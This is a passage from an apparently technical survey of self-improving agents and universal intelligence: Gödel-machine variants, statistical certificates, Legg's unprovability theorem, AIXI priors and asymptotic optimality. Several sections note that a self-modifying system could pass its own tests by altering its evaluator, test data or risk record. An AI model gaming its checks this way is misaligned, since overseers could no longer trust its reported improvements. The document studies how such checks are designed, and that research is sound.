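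A reported best score is also likely to be somewhat too high. The system evaluated each agent once, and He estimates that repeating the evaluation could shift a score by around 3 points. The agent with the highest of many scores therefore tends to owe its score partly to luck. A higher score also does not show whether a modification made the agent better at programming or only better at passing these tests.

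The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on the success of the agent's descendants. In the version that Darzi and colleagues implemented, each agent's counts of tasks solved, n_s, and tasks failed, n_f, include the results of all its descendants. The system draws a random number for each agent from a Beta(1 + n_s, 1 + n_f) distribution, whose mean is (1 + n_s) / (2 + n_s + n_f), and modifies the agent with the highest draw.

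Suppose one agent solves 24 of 48 tasks and its three children solve 36 each, while another agent solves 30 and its three children solve 20 each. The mean draw is 0.69 for the first family and 0.47 for the second, so the system usually picks the first parent, even though its own score is lower. The rule therefore favors agents that are good starting points for further changes. A Gödel machine would need a proof about those further changes, whereas this rule estimates their value from the results of changes already tried.

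Darzi and colleagues compared the rule with their own method, which predicts from a proposed edit whether it is worth testing. They chose agents on one set of tasks and scored them on another, which avoids the inflated scores that come from using the same tasks for both. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Polyglot programming benchmark, the starting agent solved 57.4% of the new tasks, the Huxley-Gödel rule reached 64.0%, and their method reached 65.2%. They also cite a 2026 system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, which reportedly scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems use different language models, so these scores do not show which selection method is best.

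### A limit on mistakes over a whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change only with a statistical certificate that the change improves its average score on a stated distribution of tasks. The system can use any data to develop a candidate, but it must then freeze the candidate and compare it with the current version on fresh samples.

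One of their tests works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. After each comparison, it multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ if only the candidate was right, multiplies it by 1 − λ if only the current version was right, and leaves it unchanged if they did equally well. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the test can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

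Wu and colleagues set a total risk budget δ and divide it among the attempts, because with a fixed error rate for each test, the chance of a mistake would grow over a long run. For example, attempt k can have an error rate of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the rates are 0.025 for attempt 1, about 0.0083 for attempt 2 and about 0.00045 for attempt 10, and they never add up to more than 0.05. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%, even though each candidate may depend on earlier results.

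Later changes need stronger evidence. With λ = 0.25, a candidate could pass on attempt 1 with 17 wins in a row but would need 35 on attempt 10. If the evidence from one attempt, measured as a likelihood ratio, also has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even in an endless run. With a limit of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the expected number is at most 50.

In an experiment on choosing settings for numerical integration, Wu and colleagues ran each method 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. When a brief screening test was the only check, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that did not help. With certificates, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. Certificates required about nine times as many comparisons, but testing every candidate at a constant 5% level used slightly fewer and also accepted no unhelpful changes.

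The risk budget made more difference in simulations with noisy effects, where 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget contained a mistake, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% of runs at the constant 5% level. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were harmless changes with no effect. In one setting, the budget reduced the average number of useful changes accepted per run from 5.36 to 5.03. A weak but real improvement had a 28.7% chance of being accepted at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level the budget allowed on attempt 10.

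They also trained an image classifier in two rounds. In round 1, the system accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh draws. In round 2, it rejected a change that had gained 0.43 points during development but showed no gain on fresh draws. In a final check on other images, the rejected version scored 0.04 points higher. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they no longer count some earlier results on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark and a lunar-landing simulation as certified improvements, because the evidence did not support accepting them.

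Unlike a Gödel machine, this system must not modify its own evaluator, test data or record of the risk budget, because it could then pass the test by making the test easier. Wu and colleagues describe two related systems from 2026, SEA and Safe Harness. SEA places similar certificates in a broader agent, but its paper leaves open whether the combination of components is safe when the agent's changes alter the data it later sees. Safe Harness studies separately whether a system can generate good changes and whether it can certify them.

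### When self-modification makes learning unreliable

Even a formal proof can justify a bad modification if the proof is about the wrong quantity. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that accept a change when they can prove it immediately raises their utility. That utility may depend on results from a finite set of data.

An agent might classify points on a line using the sign of a polynomial. If it can raise the polynomial's degree, it can keep improving its fit to the data. With 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, including random ones. The agent could prove that its fit had become perfect, but the proof would give no information about its accuracy on new points.

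The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points for which a family of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues prove that the classifiers the agent could reach through its modifications are learnable if and only if the whole collection has a finite VC dimension. Learnable here means that some fixed amount of data is enough to get close to the best classifier in the collection with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because the union of many simple families can be very flexible. If the dimension is infinite, no guarantee covers every distribution, but learning can still succeed on particular problems, and highly flexible models often do well in practice.

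Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new classifiers must belong to a predetermined collection with a VC dimension of at most K, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any classifier in the collection. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. If an agent starts with an error of 30%, the best possible error in the collection is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten changes.

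Because ε covers the entire collection, the agent can reuse the same validation data without allotting part of the permitted risk to each attempt. But the required improvement may be very large. ε is of the order of √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Ignoring constant factors, K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 would require an improvement of more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, the requirement would be about 2 points plus τ.

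These conditions must also be protected from the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping them fixed, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only changes that preserve the limit on VC dimension. They acknowledge that whatever checks such changes would need protection too.

### What a proof, a certificate and a score justify

| Evidence | What it supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a target theorem | Switching now has higher expected utility than continuing, over the rest of the machine's life | True axioms about the machine, its environment and its utility |
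| Statistical certificate | The change improves the average score on a stated distribution of tasks, with a limited risk of error over the run | Fresh, representative samples and an evaluator that the system cannot alter |
| Benchmark score | The agent solved a certain share of these tasks when tested | Tests that mark the answers correctly |

If a change raised a coding agent's true success rate from 50% to 52%, the original agent would still outscore the improved one nearly four times in ten on a 60-task benchmark, assuming their results were independent. Wu and colleagues calculate that about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a simple test a 90% chance of accepting the change on the first attempt, and about 92,000 on the tenth. A proof would need no test tasks, but it would need axioms precise enough to derive the 2-point gain from the agent's code and a description of its future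 tasks, and nobody has such axioms for a coding agent built on a language model.

How much evidence is worth demanding also depends on whether the system can undo a mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps earlier agents in its archive, so a bad modification usually wastes only the time spent testing it. A Gödel machine may overwrite its policy, proof searcher and utility function in one step, and its design doesn't guarantee that it can restore them. Wu and colleagues point out that a system that can restore an earlier version may still not recover the resources it used or the opportunities it missed.

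## 2006: Legg's theorem that powerful predictors cannot be proved powerful

AIXItl and the Gödel machine both pass over good policies that lack a proof, but neither design shows how many such policies there are. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, answered this question for programs that predict sequences of bits. He showed that, beyond a certain level of power, a formal system cannot prove any such program to be that powerful.

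### What it means to learn a sequence

Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always stops with a guess for the next one. Computing time, memory and data are unlimited. A predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, so that every guess is right from some point on, even if nobody knows when that point comes.

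P_n is the set of predictors that learn to predict every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n. A member of P_1000, for example, eventually predicts any sequence that a 125-character program can generate.

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however long and irregular its beginning. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), describes a short predictor that learns every sequence that eventually repeats a fixed block, even a block of a million random bits. It is hard for a predictor to belong to P_n because it must learn all the sequences up to complexity n, and some of those have no pattern that a simple predictor could pick up.

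### Every predictor fails on some simple sequence

Legg's Lemma 3.3 shows that for any predictor p, there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every bit. Running p and writing down the opposite of each guess produces this sequence. For example, if p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, the sequence is 101010...

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
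| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit would do well on it but fail on 1111….

The program that generates the bad sequence consists of p and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. The bad sequence then has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor.

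Random guessing gives a predictor only limited protection, because a generator can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. This keeps the predictor's success rate from rising much above one half. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with pointing out in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on some sequence. Legg adds a limit on how complex that sequence has to be.

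### Powerful predictors exist but are complex

An obvious way to build a member of P_n is to run every program of at most n bits and follow one that matches the data. But some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program that has paused will print again. Legg's Lemma 4.2 solves this problem by building into the predictor the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever.

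After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. Among the outputs that begin with the k observed bits, it picks the one whose program comes first in a fixed order and predicts that output's next bit. If no output matches, it predicts 0.

Suppose there are only four programs. A prints 0000…, B slowly prints 0101…, C quickly prints 0110 and stops, and D prints nothing, so h is 2. The true sequence is B's. At first, A and C always print the needed bits before B does, and the predictor gets the second, third and fourth bits wrong by relying on them. To guess the fifth bit, it needs two outputs of five bits. C prints only four, so the predictor waits for B and is always right from then on.

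The same thing happens for any n. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits, and the data have ruled out the wrong ones. Since there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits, h takes about n + 1 bits to write down. Legg's bound on the predictor's complexity is n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) plus a constant, or about 1,021 bits plus the constant when n is 1,000.

No member of P_n can be much simpler than this. By Lemma 3.3, every predictor p fails on some sequence of complexity at most K(p) + c. If p is in P_n, that sequence must have a complexity above n, and so

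K(p) > n − c.

This is Legg's Theorem 4.3. It also holds for complexity measures that count computing time or memory, because flipping a bit takes almost no time or memory.

### Why a proof of membership cannot exist

Theorem 7.1 concerns any consistent formal system F that can express the statement "p is in P_n". For each such system there is a number m such that, for every n above m, F cannot prove this statement about any p in P_n. The proof takes four steps:

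1. Write a program s that goes through F's proofs in order, stops at the first proof of a statement "p is in P_n", and prints p.
2. Most of s stays the same for every n: the axioms and rules of F and the code that lists proofs. The number n itself takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.
3. If s finds a proof, s is a short description of p, so K(p) is at most a constant plus those few bits.
4. By Theorem 4.3, K(p) is also greater than n − c. For large n both cannot be true, so s never finds a proof.

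If the constants add up to 1,000 bits, for example, a proof for n = 10,000 would give a description of p about 1,022 bits long, even though p needs about 10,000. Chaitin's theorem on Kolmogorov complexity rests on the same idea.

As written, the argument requires slightly more than consistency, because step 4 assumes that p really is in P_n, and a consistent system can prove false statements. This gap is easy to close in a system like ZFC. If ZFC proved that p is in P_n for some n above m, it could also prove that p is too simple to be in P_n, because it can prove Theorem 4.3 and verify that s printed p. ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it proves no such statement, true or false.

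Legg estimates, without giving a calculation, that m would be "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. Since n takes so few bits, nearly all of m comes from the length of the axioms and the proof-listing code. A system that proves some predictor is in P_5000 must therefore take 5,000 bits to describe, give or take a constant. Adding the correct value of h for n = 5,000 as an axiom would be enough, but no one knows that value.

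Rewriting a predictor in P_n does not make its power provable when n is above the threshold. Any program that makes the same guesses is also in P_n, so the theorem applies to it too. Searcher, the policy that looks for a contradiction in F, was different, because Plain behaves the same way and can be proved to perform well.

### A list that provably contains a powerful predictor

Getting close to a proof is surprisingly easy. For n = 1,000, we can write out the predictor from Lemma 4.2 once for each possible value of h, from 1 to 2^1001 − 1. F can prove Lemma 4.2, which guarantees that the candidate with the right h is in P_1000, so F can prove that at least one candidate on the list belongs to P_1000. But if 1,000 is above F's threshold, F cannot prove that any particular candidate does. The list has about 2 × 10³⁰¹ entries, so picking one at random is hopeless.

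In the example with four programs, a candidate with h = 3 would fail because it would wait forever for a third five-bit output. A candidate with h = 1 would use only the fastest program, so it would never learn B's sequence if A was always the fastest.

Running all the candidates and always following the one with the fewest mistakes so far would work if every candidate always answered, because those that kept erring would eventually have made more mistakes than one that had stopped. But the candidates with too large an h never answer, and a deadline might cut off the right one. Theorem 7.1 also rules out any finite list of predictors for which F can prove that all of them always answer and that one is in P_n, because F could then prove that the combined predictor is in P_n too.

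Legg says that beyond a certain complexity it is impossible to find these algorithms "using mathematics". That is a bit too strong, since mathematics can produce the finite list, and someone could write down the right candidate without being able to prove it is right. He also concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But experiments cannot establish whether a predictor belongs to P_n either, because one that has made a thousand mistakes may never make another, and one with a perfect record may go wrong from the next bit on. Tests can support only a different kind of claim, such as a success rate on a stated collection of sequences.

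### From predictors to agents

Legg extends both theorems to reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict, explicitly or not, which actions will lead to reward. He concludes that very powerful computable reinforcement learners must be complex and that no one can discover the extremely powerful ones mathematically.

He makes this step informally, but a simple kind of environment supports it. In each cycle the agent guesses the next bit of a fixed sequence, receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then sees the correct bit. An agent that eventually earns the full reward in every such environment of complexity up to n is a predictor in P_n, apart from a constant adjustment to n. So once n is large enough, F cannot prove that any particular agent has this property. The same is true of any broader class of environments that includes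 these guessing games.

### Which weaker guarantees escape the theorem

Requiring less accuracy on each sequence does not help much. The predictor in Lemma 3.3 gets every bit wrong, so the argument also shows that a predictor that gets at least one bit right on every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. When n is large, F cannot prove that any predictor meets this standard. Randomised predictors do better, since a fair coin is right half the time, on average, on every sequence. But when n is large, F cannot prove that any computable predictor is right 60% of the time on all sequences of complexity up to n.

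Limiting the time it takes to generate the sequences makes far more difference. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes a single short predictor that, after n bits, runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that matches the data. He proves in a few paragraphs that it learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. This performance guarantee covers a very large class of sequences, which can be of any complexity, and any computable increasing function can replace 2^n.

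Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, concludes that the difficulty lies entirely with sequences that take very many steps to compute. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. For n above 400, 2^n is larger than that, so in Hibbard's view the predictor can learn any sequence that our universe can generate. But the predictor itself would exceed Lloyd's limit, since after 400 bits it would have to run about 2^401 programs for 2^401 steps each, or some 10²⁴¹ steps in total. Hibbard leaves open whether a predictor efficient enough to build could learn the same sequences.

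Legg had considered this approach and thought it made the problem trivial, because it restricts the sequences but not the predictor's resources. He suggested restricting both and also asking how quickly the predictor learns, but warned that the analysis would be much harder.

If the source of the data is assumed to be on a known list, we can also bound how fast a predictor learns. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents such bounds alongside the 2006 theorem. Its main example is a Bayesian learner, which gives each probability model on its list a weight and predicts with the weighted average. After each observation, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the true model starts with weight w, the learner's total expected error over an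 infinite run is at most ln(1/w).

The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√a − √b)² over the possible outcomes, where a is the true probability and b the predicted one. With a million equally weighted models, the limit is 13.8. Predicting a 90% chance when the true chance is 50% gives an error of about 0.21, so the learner can make about 65 errors of that size in total, on average. A learner that follows only the model with the highest weight has a much weaker bound of 21/w, or 21 million here, though Legg and colleagues note that its actual error is often far smaller.

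These bounds do not produce a provable member of P_n. A suitable list would contain every sequence of complexity up to n. To compute the weighted average, the learner would need the information contained in h, namely which programs print forever. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem by being uncomputable, which is how it can have a proved error bound for every n. Legg and colleagues warn that Bayesian learning can fail dramatically if the true model is missing from the list. Methods that combine expert advice do not assume that the list contains the true model, but they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best expert on its list.

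### Why AIXItl's ratings can still be proved

AIXItl's ratings are proved lower bounds on a policy's average value over all environments, and Hutter argued that they can come arbitrarily close to the best possible average. This is consistent with Legg's theorem because a member of P_n must succeed on every sequence in a class, whereas a policy can fail completely in a complex environment and still keep almost all of its average value.

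Hutter's policy pᵢ shows how the two results can both hold. F can prove that pᵢ's rating is valid because the rating comes from running environment programs for only i steps. But pᵢ consists of fixed code and the number i, which takes only about 52 bits to encode when i is a trillion. In the guessing environment, pᵢ therefore guesses wrong at every step on some sequence with a complexity of about 52 bits plus a constant, and F can prove this too.

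AIXItl has the same weakness. It is a fixed program with three parameters, l, t and l_P, so a program only slightly longer can simulate it and always require the opposite of the bit it outputs. AIXItl would earn nothing in that environment, though a policy that knew the sequence would earn 1 in every cycle.

### Do successful policies rarely have guarantees?

If success means membership in P_n for n above the threshold, "rarely" is too weak. Infinitely many programs belong to P_n, but F cannot prove that any particular one does. The theorem does not show how often weaker guarantees can be proved.

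There is also no obvious way to count provable and unprovable programs. Case and Ralston showed that every program has an unprovable equivalent, but adding unused instructions to a provable program produces as many provable equivalents as one likes. Any percentage would therefore depend on how one chose the programs.

A larger problem is that the policies people call successful are almost never in P_n for large n. Once a predictor has stopped making mistakes on a sequence, it can generate the rest by taking its own guesses as input. Members of P_n must therefore take about as long to run as the slowest sequences they learn take to compute. One of these is the sequence on which the predictor from Lemma 6.2 gets every bit wrong. This sequence has low complexity because that predictor is short, yet no program can always compute its kth bit within 2^k steps, or the predictor would have learned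 it. Once n is large enough to include this sequence, every member of P_n must take exponential time again and again.

So a fast chess program or spam filter is outside P_n for large n, however well it does its job, and Theorem 7.1 does not apply to it. Whether such a program has a useful guarantee depends on its task and on what its designer can assume. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter had one because they knew the accuracy and running time of each recogniser. To give a spam filter a guarantee, someone would first have to specify what future spam will be like, a difficulty unrelated to Legg's theorem.

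### Opponents with more computing power

Hibbard extended Lemma 6.2 to a game between a predictor and an "evader", a program that reads the predictor's past guesses and wins a round whenever its next bit differs from the predictor's next guess. He proved that for any computable time limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader that stays within the limit. The same holds with the roles reversed. In both cases the winner needs enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents.

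He also ran software experiments in which each side used a lookup table that grew when that side won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. More frequent random choices could make the game stable. A guarantee for an agent that faces opponents may therefore need an assumption about how much computing power those opponents have, which is harder to check than a property of the agent's own code.

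### Does the theorem rule out provably safe AI?

The theorem soon came up in arguments about AI safety. Hibbard recounts a 2006 debate between Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to design an AI that would provably remain friendly to humans as it changed. Legg offered a separate argument that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that intentions have to be implemented in physical hardware.

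Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog post with comments from 2016, says that Legg's sketch of that separate proof turned out not to be solid. The post relies instead on the published theorem and suggests, by analogy, that a proof of friendliness may be impossible too. It expects the first superintelligent system to come from tinkering. A commenter replied that one could assume an AI is powerful and prove only that it is safe under that assumption. The post's author thought existing results for simple agents were too far from a proof for a full system to be reassuring, but he later added a note that he had become more optimistic.

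The commenter is right that Theorem 7.1 leaves room for such proofs. A program can run any predictor from the candidate list and pass on the action it chooses, unless that action is on a list of forbidden ones, in which case the program does nothing. F can prove that the whole program never outputs a forbidden action, even though it cannot prove that the predictor inside is powerful, or even that it always produces an output. Hibbard's point about hardware still applies, since the proof assumes that the machine runs the program correctly. Friendliness is also much harder to define than a list of forbidden outputs, so the proof covers only the harms the designer was able to list.

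## 2007 to 2015: What definitions of universal intelligence and optimality guarantee

Legg's theorem concerns predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to some complexity. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) instead defines machine intelligence as a policy's average performance over all environments, so a policy can fail in some of them and still score well. AIXI has the highest possible score. Later work showed that the score depends so heavily on the choice of prior that a high score guarantees little. It also showed that other definitions of optimality are either satisfied by every policy or not satisfied by AIXI.

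### Intelligence as an average over environments

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since the environment provides the rewards, it also determines the goal. They include every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. This cap makes discounting unnecessary. They wanted to avoid a fixed discount factor because it limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, which is too few for some tasks.

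The universal intelligence of a policy π, now usually called Legg-Hutter intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect there. By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it does well in only one environment, which has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions were followed by rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because many environments have regularities it can use.

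AIXI has the highest Υ score by construction, because it maximises expected reward under the prior 2^(−K(μ)) and Υ is that expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

The definition rewards sensible choices even when they turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note. By round 13, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who says no survives by luck. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the intelligent player on average, so a high score can't guarantee success in any particular game.

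The formula does give a weak guarantee for a single environment. Since the weights add up to at most 1, a policy with score s has a value of at least 1 − (1 − s)/w in an environment of weight w. If w is one half, a score of 0.9 guarantees a value of at least 0.8. But an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about 0.001, so even a score of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a value above 0 there.

### What a formal system can prove about a score

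Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition, not a practical test, because no program can compute K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as only asymptotically computable. A formal system can still prove lower bounds on a policy's score, but it often cannot prove that the score is close to the best possible.

The argument for lower bounds works for the version of the score that Leike and Hutter use, which discounts rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and includes environments that may stop responding. A program can list all the environments this version includes, but no program can list exactly the computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

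Hutter's method of approximating the best value from below also works for the score of any computable policy. A program adds up the weighted reward it has confirmed so far. Since rewards are never negative, this total never falls, and it approaches the score. If the score is 0.62, the total will eventually pass 0.61, and the record of the computation up to that point proves that the score is more than 0.61. A formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic can therefore prove every true statement of the form "this policy scores more than q", where q is a fraction.

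Proving in F that a policy is close to the best also requires an upper bound on what other policies could score, and no general method supplies one. In one example environment, the agent's first action is A or B. After A, the environment gives a reward of 0.5 forever. After B, it searches F's proofs for a contradiction. If it finds one, it gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it never responds. This environment has a weight of 0.9, and all the others share the remaining 0.1.

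A policy that always chooses A scores between 0.45 and 0.55. If F is consistent, choosing B earns nothing in the main environment, so no policy scores above 0.55 and always choosing A is within 0.1 of the best. If F were inconsistent, a policy that starts with B would score at least 0.9, and always choosing A would be at least 0.35 worse. F can prove both statements. So if F could prove that always choosing A is within 0.2 of the best, it could also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Yet F can easily prove that the policy scores at least 0.45.

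This example is adapted from Leike and Hutter's work on the computability of AIXI. They show that, for a suitable universal machine and an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy that always stays within 1/9 of the best value would solve a version of the halting problem, so no such policy is computable.

Their results also show that the argument for lower bounds works only for the score at the start, before the agent has seen anything. Calculating a policy's value after some history requires dividing by the probability of that history. A program can approximate this probability only from below too, so its estimate of the value may go up and down. The estimate still converges to the right value, but the program may never confirm a bound.

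The argument also fails for Hutter's original definition of value with an infinite horizon, which counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. This definition prefers an action that gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the environment continue with no further reward over one that gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. A program computing this value may have to remove a reward it has already counted because the environment later stops responding. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward the agent receives, so the total never falls.

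Leike and Hutter prove that some computable policies come arbitrarily close to the top score, because a program can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 steps are enough to come within about half of one percent. If each step has four possible combinations of observation and reward, the table has about 4 × 10²⁹ entries. For any fraction below this program's true score, F can prove that the program scores higher, but it may not be able to prove that the score is near the maximum. There is also no general method for finding the right table.

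### A prior that keeps AIXI on any chosen policy

AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, and the prior depends on the universal machine, or programming language, used to measure complexity. Leike and Hutter found that changing the machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

They start with any computable policy π and an ordinary universal prior, whose weighted average of all environments they call ξ. They then define an environment H that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, H gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior, called the dogmatic prior, gives weight 1/2 to H and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

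As long as the agent follows π, H and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and H keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. An agent that leaves π can therefore expect a value of at most ε/(1 + ε). If π has an expected value above ε under ξ, AIXI will follow it.

With ε = 0.01, H has about 99% of the weight, and leaving π has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI will therefore stay with π even if π's expected value is only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another policy would earn nearly 1 in the true environment. It never learns this because it never tries the other policy. The choice is correct given the prior, so a proof that AIXI maximises expected reward would not reveal a problem.

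In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third bit right, so AIXI with this prior does worse than random guessing. In another, the task is to choose among slot machines, and AIXI can stay forever with any machine that sometimes pays. However, an AIXI that maximizes only the next reward does learn to predict sequences, because later punishment has no effect on its choices.

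With a finite lifetime, a prior can even make every policy equally good. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. The machine switches the agent's action to the other one wherever the mask has a 1. Since every mask is equally likely, the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward. Every policy, including one that acts at random, therefore has the top score.

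### How AIXI can score near the bottom

The score also depends on the scorer's prior. Leike and Hutter's example uses their environment with a trap, where the first action leads either to "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) or to "hell" (0 forever). They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all environments according to an ordinary universal prior. Every policy that starts with the action that leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001.

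Suppose AIXI has a different prior and its first action leads to hell. It then scores below 0.001, while a one-line program that always takes the other action scores above 0.999. For any version of AIXI, someone who knew its first action could design a scoring prior like this one. Leike and Hutter also prove the converse, that a version of AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible on an ordinary scale.

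F can prove in a few lines that the one-line program is within 0.001 of the best, because no score exceeds 1. So whether F can prove that a policy is nearly optimal depends on the prior as well as the policy. For any computable policy π and any margin, some dogmatic universal prior puts π within that margin of the top score, and F can prove that it does. Leike and Hutter point out that even "do nothing" can be nearly the most intelligent policy under such a prior. A proof of near-optimality is therefore informative only if there is a reason to accept the prior.

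### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't use weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

Suppose that some policy ρ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that first reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than ρ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

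For example, if the policies first differ at step 11 and the discount factor is 0.9, π's advantage in this environment is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The buddy environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. F can therefore prove that a policy of always picking the worst move in chess is Pareto optimal.

### Learning to act optimally in the long run

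If no policy can be best from the start in every environment, one could instead require a policy to become optimal eventually. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero. They measure both values from the situation the policy has reached at each step. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time goes to zero.

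Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) show the difference with an example in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. One slot machine always pays 1, another always pays 0, and a policy uses the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and the average gap goes to zero. But the mistakes never stop, and with a discount factor of 0.9 each one creates a gap of at least 0.1, so the policy does not satisfy the strong condition.

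Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. Their proof can be illustrated with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions, Up and Down. In the first environment, Up always gives a reward of 0.5 and Down always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must reach some step T after which it never takes Down three times in a row, because its value at the start of each such run is at most 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, when 0.5 is available.

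The second environment is the same up to step T. After that, the third Down in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for that action and every later Down. The policy never takes Down three times in a row after step T, so it receives the same rewards and acts the same way as in the first environment, and its value stays at 0.5 or below. Switching to Down permanently would be worth 0.9², or 0.81. The gap therefore never falls below 0.31. The second environment is computable because T is a fixed number, even if nobody knows what it is.

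The proof assumes a policy that never acts at random. Leike and colleagues noted in 2016 that it was still unknown whether a randomised policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal.

Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to keep exploring, as long as it explores less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter describe a policy that meets this standard when the discount factor is constant. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a period of random actions that lasts about log n steps. It explores for only about 100 of the first million steps. But the periods keep getting longer, so it eventually discovers any reward that can be reached by a long enough sequence of unusual actions.

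No program can run this policy for all computable environments, because no program can find the first environment that fits the history. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. Their proof uses an environment that rewards only the actions the policy does not take. They did not know whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly asymptotically optimal, but thought it unlikely.

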